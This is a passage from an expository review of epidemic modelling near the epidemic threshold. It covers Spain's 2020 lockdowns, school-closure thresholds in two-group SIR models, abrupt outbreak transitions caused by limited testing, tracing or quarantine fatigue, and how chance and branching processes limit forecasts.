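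The model does not include this delay, so it treats the counts from 11 to 29 March as 18 days of evidence about the lockdown, although only about six days of those counts reflected its effect. This may have pushed the forecast towards failure more than the threshold did, because the model counted growth from before the lockdown as growth that continued despite it.

### The case for the second lockdown

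Hyafil and Moriña (2021), in *Analysis of the impact of lockdown on the reproduction number*, came to the opposite conclusion about the same weeks. They worked backwards from hospital admissions to infections and estimated one average reproduction number for each stage of the restrictions:

| Stage | Reproduction number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lockdown | 5.89 | 5.46 to 7.09 |
| First lockdown | 1.86 | 1.10 to 2.63 |
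| Non-essential businesses closed | 0.48 | 0.15 to 1.17 |

Confirmed cases gave a similar pattern, with a reproduction number of 2.22 for the first lockdown and 0.85 after the closure. Hyafil and Moriña concluded that only the stricter lockdown had brought the number below 1.

A mid-March peak in infections does not by itself show that the lockdown was strong enough to stop the epidemic. In the model, people stay infectious for 20 days on average, so the number of infectious people barely changes overnight. When the reproduction number drops from 5.89 to 1.86, daily infections immediately fall to about a third, then grow again by about 4% a day. Infections would therefore have peaked on the eve of the lockdown even if it was too weak. But in that case the number of people developing symptoms should have started to rise again before the end of March, and Redondo-Bravo and colleagues found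 a steady decline.

The delays that Hyafil and Moriña assumed could explain part of the conflict. They assumed that hospital admission typically came about 10 days after infection. In Redondo-Bravo and colleagues' data, patients entered hospital a median of seven days after their symptoms began, which suggests about 12 days from infection to admission. If the assumed delay is too short, the model dates infections too late, and a decline that began under the first lockdown can appear to start after the closure. Averaging the reproduction number over each stage has a similar effect, because a number that starts high and ends below 1 can still average more than 1.

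The data on deaths gave a different result. Deaths occur so long after infection that Hyafil and Moriña could not separate the two stages of lockdown, so they estimated a single reproduction number of 0.49 for both. They consider hospital admissions more reliable, but acknowledge that the discrepancy shows how large the biases could be.

Santamaría and Hortal found "no identifiable effect" of the tighter lockdown. They looked for sudden changes in the growth of total reported cases and found that growth had slowed in five steps. After subtracting the 12-day delay, they dated the last two steps to infections around 20 and 24 March, before the tighter lockdown began. But their data end on 13 April, which corresponds to infections on about 1 April, when the tighter lockdown had only just begun, so they could hardly have detected its effect. The earlier slowdown is also hard to interpret, because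 total cases grow by a smaller percentage each day even if the number of daily new cases stays constant.

The best test came on 13 April, when Spain let non-essential businesses reopen and largely returned to the rules of the first lockdown. Hyafil and Moriña warned that this could lead to a new surge. If the reproduction number had gone back to 1.86, infections would have doubled by the end of the month. Instead, active cases peaked five days after the reopening and then declined. Immunity cannot have made much difference, since only about 5% of the population had caught the virus. People may have been more careful in April than in March, but the simplest explanation is that the first lockdown was already strong enough to make infections fall. If so, the forecast had given the actual outcome a 26% chance, but that does not prove the 26% was wrong.

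The end of the epidemic remained unpredictable after the peak. Castro and colleagues refitted their model with data up to 18 April, and the actual numbers departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, the date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months, around a central estimate of the end of October.

### A threshold for schools

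Gandolfi and colleagues originally wanted to measure how much open schools contributed to COVID-19. Their models fitted the data well but relied on values from other studies, such as how long symptoms last and how susceptible each age group is. Small changes in these values reversed the result, and the researchers "kept oscillating" between concluding that schools were to blame and concluding that they weren't. Published studies also reached opposite conclusions about schools, sometimes from almost the same data.

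The SIR model used to explain the opposite conclusions divides the population into two groups, people in schools (group 1) and everyone else (group 2). S1 and S2 are the susceptible members of each group as shares of the total population. β11 is the transmission rate within schools, β22 is the rate outside them, and β12 and β21 are the rates between the groups. Time is measured in infectious periods, each about 10 to 14 days.

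Each group has its own reproduction number, which is A = β11·S1 for schools and B = β22·S2 for everyone else. For the whole population, the reproduction number is

R = ½·[A + B + √((A − B)² + 4·β12·β21·S1·S2)]

If the groups never mixed, R would simply be the larger of A and B, because the faster epidemic would soon account for almost all infections. Closing schools would then slow overall growth only if the virus spread faster inside schools than outside. The threshold is where A equals B:

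β11* = β22·S2/S1

In their example, schools contain 20% of the population, β22 is 2 and the rates between groups are 0.5, so the threshold is 8. With schools closed, which means setting β11 to zero, infections grow at a rate of 0.62 per infectious period. With schools open, the growth rate depends on β11:

| Transmission rate in schools (β11) | Growth rate with schools open | Reduction from closing them |
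|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 1.45 | 0.82 |

The benefit of closing schools grows steadily faster as β11 rises from 6 to 10. Gandolfi and colleagues call this a phase transition, although mixing between the groups smooths the change, so there is no sudden jump at the threshold of 8. Still, an estimate 25% below the threshold makes closures look almost pointless, while one 25% above it makes them look very effective.

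This threshold is also different from the epidemic threshold. Every epidemic in the table has a reproduction number well above 1 and grows with or without schools, so the only question is how much schools add to that growth.

### Two epidemics with similar totals

Gandolfi and colleagues then constructed two epidemics, one driven by schools and one by the rest of the community. They gave them different numbers of initial infections, added noise, and described the resulting curves as "basically indistinguishable". The growth rates in this table follow from the formula for R, with the same group sizes and mixing rates as before:

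| | School-driven epidemic | Community-driven epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| β11 (in schools) | 10 | 6 |
| β22 (outside schools) | 2 | 2.57 |
| Threshold for β11 | 8 | 10.3 |
| Initial infections per million people | 30 | 5.5 |
| Growth rate with schools open | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Growth rate with schools closed | 0.62 | 1.08 |

With schools open, the two epidemics grow almost equally fast. Closing schools nearly halves the growth rate of the school-driven epidemic but hardly affects the community-driven one. If schools had been closed from the start, the school-driven epidemic would have about 71% fewer active cases after five infectious periods, and the community-driven one about 13% fewer.

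The paper's text reverses these conclusions. It correctly places the school-driven epidemic above the threshold, but then states that closing schools in that case would be "basically useless" and that the opposite holds for the community-driven epidemic. This is probably a writing error, because it contradicts the formula and the rest of the paper. It doesn't affect the argument, since a researcher who saw only the total number of cases could still reach either conclusion.

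The curves may also be less alike than the paper suggests. With the example's group sizes and mixing rates, the school-driven epidemic has about 1.7 times as many active cases as the other after five infectious periods. Starting it with about 18 infections per million instead of 30 would remove this gap. Since nobody knows the number of initial infections, researchers could not use the gap to decide between the two explanations.

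Patients' ages would help much more. Once growth is steady, people in schools make up about 55% of infections in the school-driven epidemic but only 10% in the community-driven one. Testing misses many infections in children because their symptoms are often mild. But for the school-driven epidemic to look community-driven, testing would have to detect infections in schools about 11 times less often than infections elsewhere. The researcher can therefore reach opposite conclusions mainly because the data give only a total, and a random survey that recorded people's ages could probably show which epidemic is happening.

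The transmission rate in schools is two-thirds higher in one epidemic than in the other, so this example also involves more than a small error. Total case counts don't show how much transmission happens in schools and how much in the community, just as early counts don't determine β and γ. This uncertainty matters because of the threshold: whether closing schools is worthwhile depends on the school and community transmission rates.

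### The same schools at different times

The importance of schools also depends on how much the virus spreads elsewhere. In Gandolfi and colleagues' lockdown example, transmission outside schools and between the groups falls by half. The threshold for β11, which in this case is an ordinary epidemic threshold, then drops from 8 to about 4.8.

If schools have a transmission rate of 6, closing them during the uncontrolled outbreak reduces the growth rate only from 0.68 to 0.62. During the lockdown, closing them lowers the reproduction number from 1.22 to 0.81, so the epidemic shrinks instead of growing.

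Rozhnova and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more detailed model of the Netherlands. Measures in schools could help considerably if the reproduction number was still close to 1 and the government could not or would not reduce other contacts further. The benefit was largest for older pupils.

Vaccinating only adults has a similar effect. As adults become immune, schools account for a growing share of the remaining transmission. The threshold in the example is then 5, the value at which each infected pupil infects one other pupil on average. Gandolfi and colleagues doubted that schools could stay below this threshold for long and concluded that children would need vaccines too.

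Gandolfi and colleagues also concluded that schools could stay open at any stage of the pandemic if strict rules kept transmission low enough. This follows from the model but is hard to apply, because the permitted transmission rate changes with the restrictions outside schools. They concede that this rate may be difficult to determine or achieve.

### Does the threshold explain the dispute over closures?

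The studies that Gandolfi and colleagues reviewed disagreed about how much schools contributed to the spread of COVID-19. In Japan, Iwata and colleagues found no sign that closing schools had reduced infections. In the United States, Matzinger and colleagues found that closures had halved the infection rate. Yuan and colleagues modelled Toronto and concluded that community spread, not the reopening of schools, drove the return of the virus. A French model by Di Domenico and colleagues instead showed sharp increases in infections after schools reopened.

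Gandolfi and colleagues explain these results by inferring that transmission in schools was below the threshold if a study found little effect and above it if the study found a large effect. Any result would fit this explanation. To test it, researchers would need to estimate transmission inside and outside schools first and then predict the effect of closing schools. The published studies often do not allow this. The Toronto paper, for example, does not list its model's parameters.

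The most direct evidence comes from a model of Bogotá by España and colleagues, who varied the share of pupils allowed back into classrooms. Reopening had almost no effect up to 50% of capacity and a substantial effect above 75%. A threshold would produce this pattern, but so would any effect that grows faster than the number of pupils. The result is also simulated rather than observed.

Some of the studies also measured different things. Ismail and colleagues in England and Larosa and colleagues in Italy looked for infections inside reopened schools and found few. Such studies show how much the virus spreads in particular schools with particular precautions, but not how a national closure would change the epidemic, which also depends on whom pupils meet when they stay at home. A study of infections in schools and a study of national closures can therefore both be correct even if they appear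 to disagree.

For the studies that tried to measure the effect of school closures, timing is a more basic problem than the threshold. Governments usually closed schools within days of banning events, shutting restaurants or telling people to stay at home, so a statistical model can attribute the same drop in infections to school closures or to any of the other measures. Hyafil and Moriña did not try to estimate the effect of school closures in Spain, because the measures came too close together and most regions introduced them at the same time.

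Later evidence on school closures was also mixed. Walsh and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed 40 observational studies. Half of the more reliable studies of closures reported a reduction in transmission, by as much as 60%, and half found no effect. Reopening schools usually did not increase transmission where infections were low and schools took precautions. This is compatible with a threshold, since precautions lower β11. But Walsh and colleagues considered the effect of closures uncertain mainly because many other measures had started at about the same time.

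## When does a slight difference change the outcome abruptly?

A slight difference can change the outcome of an epidemic abruptly if control measures weaken as cases rise. In the plain SIR model, rising infections use up susceptible people and slow the epidemic, so a slightly higher R0 makes the epidemic only slightly larger. But when testing or contact tracing is limited, the epidemic speeds up once cases exceed the limit, because each new case leaves less capacity for the others.

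When the change is abrupt, two epidemics with almost the same parameters end very differently, even though infections still grow from day to day. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* explicitly distinguishes this jump in outcome from the growth of infections over time. The terms can confuse readers because a "critical point" in physics marks a continuous change, while a "critical transition" in research on tipping points is an abrupt one, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026).

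### How a capacity limit speeds up an epidemic

Börner, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Explosive Transitions in Epidemic Dynamics*, add a single term to the SIR model. Health authorities find and isolate infectious people at a rate δ, but can isolate at most κ people per day. If I is the number of infectious people, then

dI/dt = β·s·I − γ·I − min(δ·I, κ)

where min means the smaller of the two values.

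Suppose a city of ten million people can isolate 100 people a day. Without isolation, people stay infectious for ten days on average (γ = 0.1), and isolation halves this time (δ = 0.1). If R0 is 2.1, isolation lowers the reproduction number to 1.05, and infections double every 69 days. At 1,000 infectious people, the city reaches its limit. Any further cases wait longer for isolation and infect more people in the meantime, which raises the reproduction number. That produces more cases, and the wait becomes longer still:

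| Infectious people | Isolated per day | Reproduction number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.05 | 69 days |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.40 | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.75 | 8 days |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.91 | 7 days |

Cases here grow faster than exponentially because the doubling time shrinks instead of staying constant. Isolation soon makes almost no difference, and the epidemic infects about 82% of the population, as it would have without any isolation.

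If R0 is 1.9 instead of 2.1, isolation lowers the reproduction number to 0.95, and an outbreak that starts with 100 infectious people dies out after about 2,000 infections. At an R0 of 2.1, the same outbreak causes more than eight million infections. Without isolation, the epidemic would infect 77% of the population at an R0 of 1.9 and 82% at 2.1.

### A simulated population with limited testing

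Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, found such a jump in a more detailed simulation. They placed ten million people on a grid. Every day, each infectious person could infect four fixed neighbours and one randomly chosen stranger. Half of those infected had clear symptoms and went into quarantine immediately. Once they tested positive, their neighbours were quarantined and joined a queue for testing, which was limited to 1,000 people a day. People with weak or no symptoms were detected only if they were neighbours of a known case.

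When the outbreak started from 100 infections, testing and tracing contained it as long as R0 was below about 2.5. Just above that value, about half of the population caught the disease. In runs without testing, the epidemic began to spread at an R0 of 1, and its size increased gradually as R0 rose.

The two kinds of outbreak looked much alike early on. Testing lowered the reproduction number to slightly below 1 when R0 was 2.3 and to slightly above 1 when it was 2.7. In the second case, infections grew slowly until the testing queue exceeded 1,000 people a day, and then the reproduction number began to rise. The abrupt change in outcome also appeared with ten times as many tests, with test numbers that rose daily, and in several other contact networks.

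Scarselli and colleagues then simulated lockdowns. They started with 10,000 infectious people and an R0 of 2, and lowered R0 for 30 days. The lockdown stopped the epidemic only if it reduced R0 by more than about 0.5. A slightly weaker one brought daily cases down at first, but too many people were still waiting for tests when it ended, and the epidemic eventually infected a large share of the population. Their 2020 preprint, which used a higher transmission probability, put the required reduction at about 0.7, so the abrupt change in outcome is a more dependable result than the exact reduction at which it occurs.

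### Running out of test kits

Zlatić, Barjašić and colleagues (2020), in *Bi-stability of SUDR+K model of epidemics and test kits*, modelled a stock of test kits that grows at a constant rate and shrinks as people use them. They divided infected people into undetected ones, who can infect others, and detected ones, who cannot. With u for the undetected share of the population and k for the number of kits per person,

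ds/dt = −β·s·u

du/dt = β·s·u − δ·k·u − γ·u

d(detected)/dt = δ·k·u − γ·(detected)

d(removed)/dt = γ·(u + detected)

dk/dt = α − ε·δ·k·u

Here α is the number of new kits per person per day, and ε is the number of kits needed to find one infection. The detection efficiency δ measures how readily the available kits find infected people.

Zlatić and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in this efficiency. At 36.98, undetected infections peaked between days 100 and 150, and almost nobody caught the disease. At 36.95, they peaked between days 250 and 300, and more than half of the population caught it. Small changes in the supply of kits or in the number of initial infections had the same effect.

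A difference of 0.08% can change the outcome because the balance between infections and test kits is unstable. With the paper's values, a city of a million people receives 71 kits a day and uses two for each infection it finds, so a steady supply finds about 36 infections a day. Infections and stock stay constant at about 230 undetected infections and 4,300 kits. With slightly more infections, people use kits faster than new ones arrive, and the remaining kits find a smaller share of cases. With slightly fewer, the stock grows and testing ends the outbreak. Near the balance, a deviation doubles about every 16 days, so a difference of 0.08% takes roughly five months to become as large as the quantities themselves.

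No health service could know its detection efficiency to within 0.08%. However, such a small difference matters only when an epidemic comes very close to the balance, and Zlatić and colleagues chose their two values to show this. They call their work a "toy model" that is not calibrated and cannot make quantitative predictions. The model is useful because the switch also occurred when they described detection with other formulas.

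### Two outcomes under the same conditions

A system is bistable if it can end in two different states under the same parameters, depending on where it starts. The city that can isolate 100 people a day is an example. At an R0 of 1.9, infections grow if the number of infectious people is above

κ/(β − γ) = 100/0.09 ≈ 1,100

and shrink if it is below. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 infectious people leads to about 20,000 infections in total. One that starts with 1,200 infects more than seven million people.

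A forecaster who measured the reproduction number during a small outbreak in this city would find 0.95 and expect any outbreak to die out. Mathematicians call a threshold like this one a backward bifurcation, meaning that a large epidemic is possible even though the reproduction number is below 1 when there are few cases.

In Scarselli and colleagues' lockdown runs, the outcome also depends on the starting state. At an R0 of 2, testing would have contained an outbreak that started from 100 infections, but not one that had already reached 10,000.

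#### Contact tracing in Germany

In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2020) built a model based on German conditions. It separates hidden infections, in people who live as usual, from traced infections, in people who isolate. They estimated that testing alone could contain the virus if each hidden case infected no more than about 1.4 others. Adding contact tracing raised this limit to about 1.9, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.7.

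Between the two limits, the outcome depends on whether tracing keeps working. Contreras and colleagues set the hidden reproduction number to 1.8 and added 4,000 infections from abroad, most of them within a week, as might happen when people return from summer holidays. Health offices that could trace contacts for up to 718 new cases a day contained the outbreak, but those that could handle only 470 lost control. Repeated waves of arrivals could also overwhelm tracing, even if each was manageable alone. Tracing failed after the second wave when 3,331 cases arrived every six weeks, and after the third when they arrived every three months.

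A slight change in behaviour can also overwhelm tracing, but only after a long delay. When Contreras and colleagues raised the hidden reproduction number from 1.8 to 2.0, cases grew slowly for about 100 days, then reached the tracing limit and rose sharply, although nobody's behaviour had changed again. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first three months would have missed the sharp rise.

Loss of control can be temporary. Contreras and colleagues note that a short, strict lockdown can bring cases back below the limit, after which tracing can contain them again. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* used a different model and found that even a temporary halt to tracing did no lasting damage if cases stayed within capacity until tracing resumed.

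#### Quarantine fatigue

Control measures can also weaken because people stop following them. *Explosive epidemic transitions induced by quarantine fatigue* (Valdez, 2023) simulates people who obey a fixed number of quarantine orders and then ignore the rest. Each person belongs to three groups of seven, such as a household or a workplace. When testing detects an infected person, that person and all their contacts go into quarantine.

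In one example, an infected person infects everyone else in a group unless quarantine prevents it, and testing detects 40% of infected people before they can infect others. When the virus enters a new group, it infects six people, and the group escapes quarantine only if testing misses all six, which has a probability of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Each of the six can then infect 12 people in their two other groups, so the reproduction number is 12 × 0.047, or 0.56.

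A single infection cannot start an epidemic under these conditions. But when Valdez raised the share of people infected at the start past a critical value, the final size of the outbreak jumped. In other runs that all started with 1% of people infected, the outbreak either stayed near that level or reached almost everyone, depending on the rates of transmission and detection. The boundary between these outcomes also depended on how many quarantine orders people would obey.

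This can't be detected in small outbreaks, because hardly anyone is quarantined twice and so fatigue never sets in. The reproduction number is therefore the same whether people would obey one quarantine order or ten. An estimate of 0.56 from a few cases could be exactly right and still be no guide to what would happen if thousands of infected people arrived at once.

Fatigue makes the jump more likely but isn't always necessary. In *Epidemic control in networks with cliques*, Valdez, Vassallo and Braunstein (2023) found a jump in an earlier version of the model, in which isolated people never return to their groups. Their simulations suggest that quarantine became less effective as the outbreak went on. This may be because groups lose members, and a smaller group is less likely to include someone who tests positive.

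#### Why going back may not be enough

In a bistable system, undoing the change that caused a large epidemic may not end it. *Exact moment equivalence and structural nonidentifiability in nonlinear epidemics* (2026) gives an example in which infections reinforce one another. When R0 is between 0.64 and 1, the disease can either die out or persist indefinitely. If R0 rises slightly above 1 and the disease takes hold, lowering R0 back to 0.95 reduces infections, but the disease persists unless R0 falls below 0.64.

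### Is it really a jump?

Börner and colleagues show that outbreak size jumps only if capacity grows more slowly than the population. If capacity is a fixed share of the population, the change is continuous but can be extremely steep.

In the city of ten million, outbreaks become possible at an R0 of 2. Outbreaks with an R0 just above 2 run out of susceptible people before they reach the isolation limit. At an R0 of about 2.03, an outbreak infects 2.8% of the population and reaches the limit. Above that R0, the outbreak size rises steeply towards 80% of the population. A city with 100 times the isolation capacity would reach its limit only at an R0 of 2.32, in an outbreak that infects 26% of the population.

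Börner and colleagues also replaced the fixed limit with one that takes effect gradually. The curve became smooth but stayed steep, and they note that data from a single outbreak may not distinguish a gradual limit from a fixed one. The difference hardly matters to a forecaster, since nobody can estimate R0 to within 0.03.

The outcome depends more on how much the control measure reduced transmission before it failed. Suppose it kept the reproduction number at 0.95. If it had reduced transmission by 60%, its complete failure would raise the number to 2.4, enough to infect 88% of the population. If it had reduced transmission by only 10%, the number would rise to 1.06, and the epidemic would infect about 10% of the population.

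Scarselli and colleagues assume very effective control, in which everyone with clear symptoms isolates immediately and tracing finds all of their regular contacts. Outbreaks in their model could be contained with 0.1 tests per 1,000 people per day, while the simulations in *Containment of COVID-19* needed between 0.7 and 9.1. Early studies from several countries also found contrasting results in practice, according to *Evaluating the impact of test-trace-isolate for COVID-19 management and alternative strategies*. Where tracing achieved little, its collapse could not have caused a large jump.

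How abruptly the outcome changes also depends on how likely infected people are to infect their contacts. Valdez (2025), in *Superexponential growth of epidemics in networks with cliques*, found an abrupt change when this probability was very high and something closer to a gradual one when it was low.

### Policy, behaviour and regional differences

These models mostly keep policy and behaviour fixed while an epidemic grows out of control, but real governments react. Scarselli and colleagues acknowledge that a country could still avert the large epidemic by tightening restrictions soon after growth accelerates, but only with a long lockdown. A small difference in R0 might then greatly change the length of the lockdown while having little effect on the number of infections.

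Healthcare capacity can also grow during an epidemic. *Nonsmooth bifurcations and delay-induced stability switching in a Filippov system* (2026) models a health service that admits more patients once infections pass a threshold and adjusts its capacity to the epidemic. Under some conditions, infections in the model settle at the threshold instead of growing out of control.

Voluntary caution can have a similar effect. In Manrubia and Zanette's simulation, it kept the reproduction number close to 1. But behaviour can also cause jumps. In *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay* (2026), people at first take more precautions as the virus becomes more infectious, and infections fall. Beyond a critical point, precautions no longer seem worthwhile to individuals, so everyone abandons them at once and infections surge. *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease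 Models* describes a jump in epidemic size when fear of the disease reinforces itself. Whether behaviour smooths the outcome therefore depends on whether people become more careful or give up as infections rise.

Regional differences should make national totals change more gradually. If ten equally large regions lose control at R0 values spread between 2.3 and 2.7, the national total rises in ten small steps as R0 increases. This works only if the regions are fairly isolated from one another, because a region that has lost control exports infections. In Contreras and colleagues' model, such arrivals can overwhelm tracing elsewhere, so the regions could lose control in quick succession.

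### Evidence from real epidemics

Studies of real epidemics have found the faster-than-exponential growth that the models predict, but this is weaker evidence than a jump in the outcome would be. Scarselli and colleagues point to Italy's second COVID-19 wave in autumn 2020, when cases grew slowly at first and then faster than exponentially, while the share of positive tests rose, as it did in their simulation. They compared the simulation with the Italian data only qualitatively.

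Budanur and Hof (2021), in *An autonomous compartmental model for accelerating epidemics*, fitted three models to Austria's reported cases between 1 September and 3 November 2020. Two were versions of the ordinary SEIR model, with errors of up to 39% and 69%. The third included limited contact tracing and had errors of up to 25%. In this model, growth accelerated when tracing reached its limit, although the infectiousness of the virus did not change.

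The better fit of the limited-tracing model is only moderate evidence for it, because it had seven adjustable values while the ordinary models had two. Its errors were also far larger than random Poisson variation would produce. Budanur and Hof acknowledge that an ordinary model with a rising transmission rate could also have matched the cases. People were spending more time indoors, and travellers were bringing in infections.

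Budanur and Hof argue that season and travel do not explain why the share of positive tests rose as growth accelerated. But this share also rises when infections grow for any other reason and testing doesn't keep pace. The rise is a useful warning that tests were becoming scarce, but it doesn't show that the scarcity caused the acceleration. A better check would be to compare regions that reached their tracing limits at different times and see whether growth accelerated in each region just afterwards.

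We can't tell from either country what would have happened without further intervention. Austria went into lockdown on 3 November, and cases began to fall about a week later. Budanur and Hof roughly reproduced the decline by cutting transmission to 45% of its previous level. In their simulations, waiting until tracing had broken down meant a longer lockdown was needed, whereas in an ordinary SEIR model a later lockdown could be shorter. They therefore recommend a lockdown as soon as the share of positive tests rises steadily.

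## How do chance and superspreading affect the forecast?

Chance largely decides whether a small outbreak near the threshold grows or dies out, so a forecast from a few cases can fail even if the forecaster knows R exactly. Superspreading, in which a few people cause most infections, makes early extinction more likely. Chance matters much less once thousands of people are infectious, because random differences in how many others each person infects average out.

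### Outbreaks as branching processes

The SIR equations treat infection as a smooth flow, so ten cases with R = 1.05 always grow into an epidemic. In reality, each case infects a whole number of people, often none. A branching process models this by having each case infect a random number of people, who then do the same. It assumes that cases infect people independently and that there are always plenty of susceptible people, so it suits small outbreaks.

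Suppose that infectious periods vary exponentially around their mean, as the SIR model implies. An infectious person then infects someone before recovering with probability R/(1 + R) and recovers first with probability 1/(1 + R). Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one case dies out. If the person recovers first, the outbreak is over. If they infect someone first, there are two infectious people, and both chains of infection have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

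q = 1/(1 + R) + q²·R/(1 + R)

The solutions are 1 and 1/R. Below the threshold, every outbreak dies out. Above it, an outbreak from one case dies out with probability 1/R, and an outbreak from n cases with probability (1/R)^n:

| R | Dies out from 1 case | From 10 cases | From 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 16% | Almost never |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | Almost never |

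With ten cases and an R of 1.05, an outbreak is therefore more likely to die out than to take off, although the final-size equation predicts that 9.4% of the population will catch the disease. The more cases there are, the closer R has to be to the threshold for chance to decide the outcome. The two outcomes are equally likely at R = 2 with one case, 1.07 with ten and 1.007 with 100.

In *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models*, Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024) checked the formula against simulated epidemics in a population of 100,000 and found good agreement. Well above the threshold, outbreaks either ended after a few cases or came close to the size that the SIR equations predict. A single-number forecast would give the average of these two outcomes, which doesn't describe either one.

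### How large is an outbreak that dies out?

Below the threshold, one case leads on average to R further cases, then R², and so on. The average outbreak, including the first case, therefore has 1/(1 − R) cases. With exponential infectious periods, its standard deviation is

√( R·(1 + R) / (1 − R)³ )

| R | Average size | Standard deviation | Ratio of the two | Share of first cases that infect nobody |
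|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41 | 4.1 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 14 | 50% |

As R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average outbreak size grows tenfold and the standard deviation grows 34-fold. The typical outbreak hardly changes, since at least half of all first cases infect nobody at either value. Rare large outbreaks account for most of the average, so a forecast of the average will be much too high for most outbreaks and much too low for a few.

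Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, measured how predictable an outbreak is by dividing the standard deviation of its size by the average size. This ratio drops below 1, Drake's benchmark for a reliable forecast, only if infectious people leave the population at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others, which means an R of at most 0.41. To reach this R for a disease with an R0 of 2 and five-day infections, health workers would have to isolate people after about one day on average. Drake applied the calculation to nine diseases, including measles, mumps and whooping cough, and concluded that precise forecasts of outbreak size will often be impossible, even if the rates are known perfectly.

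Drake also simulated outbreaks that start above the threshold, with an R0 of 2 or about 1.1, and then control measures reduce R to 0.5. Longer delays before control increased both the average outbreak size and the relative spread of sizes. The ratio was above 1 in every example and higher for the outbreak that started close to the threshold.

These limits apply to forecasts made from the first case. If n people are already infectious, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean outbreak size is smaller by a factor of √n, because their chains of infection are independent. The ratio falls to 1 with 17 infectious people at R = 0.9, and with 197 at R = 0.99. Forecasts of outbreak size therefore improve as an outbreak grows, but near the threshold they become useful only after many more cases.

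### Outbreaks at the threshold

At exactly R = 1, an outbreak from one case still dies out eventually, but it has no typical size. The probability that it infects exactly n people is approximately

0.28·n^(−3/2)

This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. About 5.6% of outbreaks infect more than 100 people and 0.56% infect more than 10,000, so raising the size threshold a hundredfold makes outbreaks only ten times rarer. In an infinite population, the average outbreak size would be infinite.

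Shu, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Numerical identification of epidemic thresholds for susceptible-infected-recovered model on finite-size networks*, found the same pattern in a simulated network where everyone had ten contacts. Slightly below the threshold, larger outbreaks were exponentially rarer. At the threshold, outbreak sizes followed the power law. Slightly above it, outbreaks were either tiny or reached about a fifth of the population.

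In a real population, a large outbreak limits itself by using up susceptible people. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2012), in *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*, estimate the maximum size by calculating the average outbreak size in two ways. If the largest outbreaks infect M out of N people, they reduce R to about 1 − M/N, and the average outbreak at that R has N/M cases. If outbreak sizes follow a power law up to M, their average is roughly √M. The two averages are equal when M is about N^(2/3), which makes the average size proportional to N^(1/3).

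In a population of a million, the largest outbreaks at the threshold infect on the order of 10,000 people, or 1%. Krapivsky (2020), in *Infection process near criticality*, calculates that the average outbreak in a population of N infects 1.45·N^(1/3) people. For a million people, that is 145 cases, with a standard deviation of about 2,000.

By the same reasoning, an outbreak behaves this way when R is within about N^(−1/3) of 1, which is 0.01 in a population of a million and 0.1 in a town of a thousand. In the town, an R of 0.95 and an R of 1.05 would produce much the same range of outbreaks, so a forecaster would learn little from knowing whether R is above or below 1. According to *Solution of an infection model near threshold*, the final-size equation becomes reliable only well above this range, and even there only for outbreaks that survive their first few infections.

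Early estimates of R can also be too high even if the case counts are complete, because health authorities are more likely to notice outbreaks that survive. At R = 1, the probability that an outbreak from one case is still active after t infectious periods is 1/(1 + t), and those still active have an average of 1 + t infectious people. After 20 infectious periods, one outbreak in 21 survives, with an average of 21 infectious people. An outbreak of that size looks like one that has been growing steadily with an R of about 1.15.

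### Chance versus parameter uncertainty

A forecast can be uncertain because R is unknown (parameter uncertainty) or because infection is random even when R is known (chance uncertainty). Many models include only parameter uncertainty. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty* that such models greatly underestimate the risk of a large epidemic.

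Researchers used a branching process whose infection rate changes over time and divided its variance into three parts. The first comes from how long people are infectious, and the second from how many others they infect. The third is inherited from earlier infections, because a few extra cases in the first weeks can lead to many more later. In their simulated example, this third part soon became the largest. The second of two waves had fewer infections on average than the first but a higher variance, even without superspreading.

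Penn and colleagues then applied the method to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. In their pessimistic scenario, with the infection rate at the upper end of its estimated range, the outbreak could have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size. In the optimistic scenario, it could have reached at most about its actual size. For a forecast starting on day 60, with R somewhere between 0.38 and 0.83, including chance made the uncertainty 1.3 times as large.

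For their second example, they modelled COVID-19 in the United Kingdom from 31 January to 16 March 2020, using only what was known about the disease by then, including an R0 between 2 and 4. With chance included, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths as it did. If all transmission had stopped on 17 March, the uncertainty about deaths among people already infected would still have been 2.5 times the actual number.

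The sixfold figure for Hong Kong overstates the role of chance because it also depends on a high infection rate. The day-60 forecast separates these two effects better, and in that forecast chance added only 30%. Penn and colleagues assume that everyone mixes with everyone, which they think exaggerates the randomness, but they also leave out cultural and behavioural differences that could increase it.

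How much chance matters depends mainly on the number of infectious people. At R = 1, each infectious person today leads on average to ten infections and ten recoveries over the next ten infectious periods. Each of these events randomly raises or lowers the number of infectious people by one, so with I infectious people at the start, the standard deviation is √(20·I). The table compares this with the effect of an error of 0.05 in R:

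| Infectious people today | Standard deviation from chance | Expected number if R is 0.95 | Expected number if R is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 141 | 607 | 1,649 |
| 100,000 | 1,414 | 60,700 | 164,900 |

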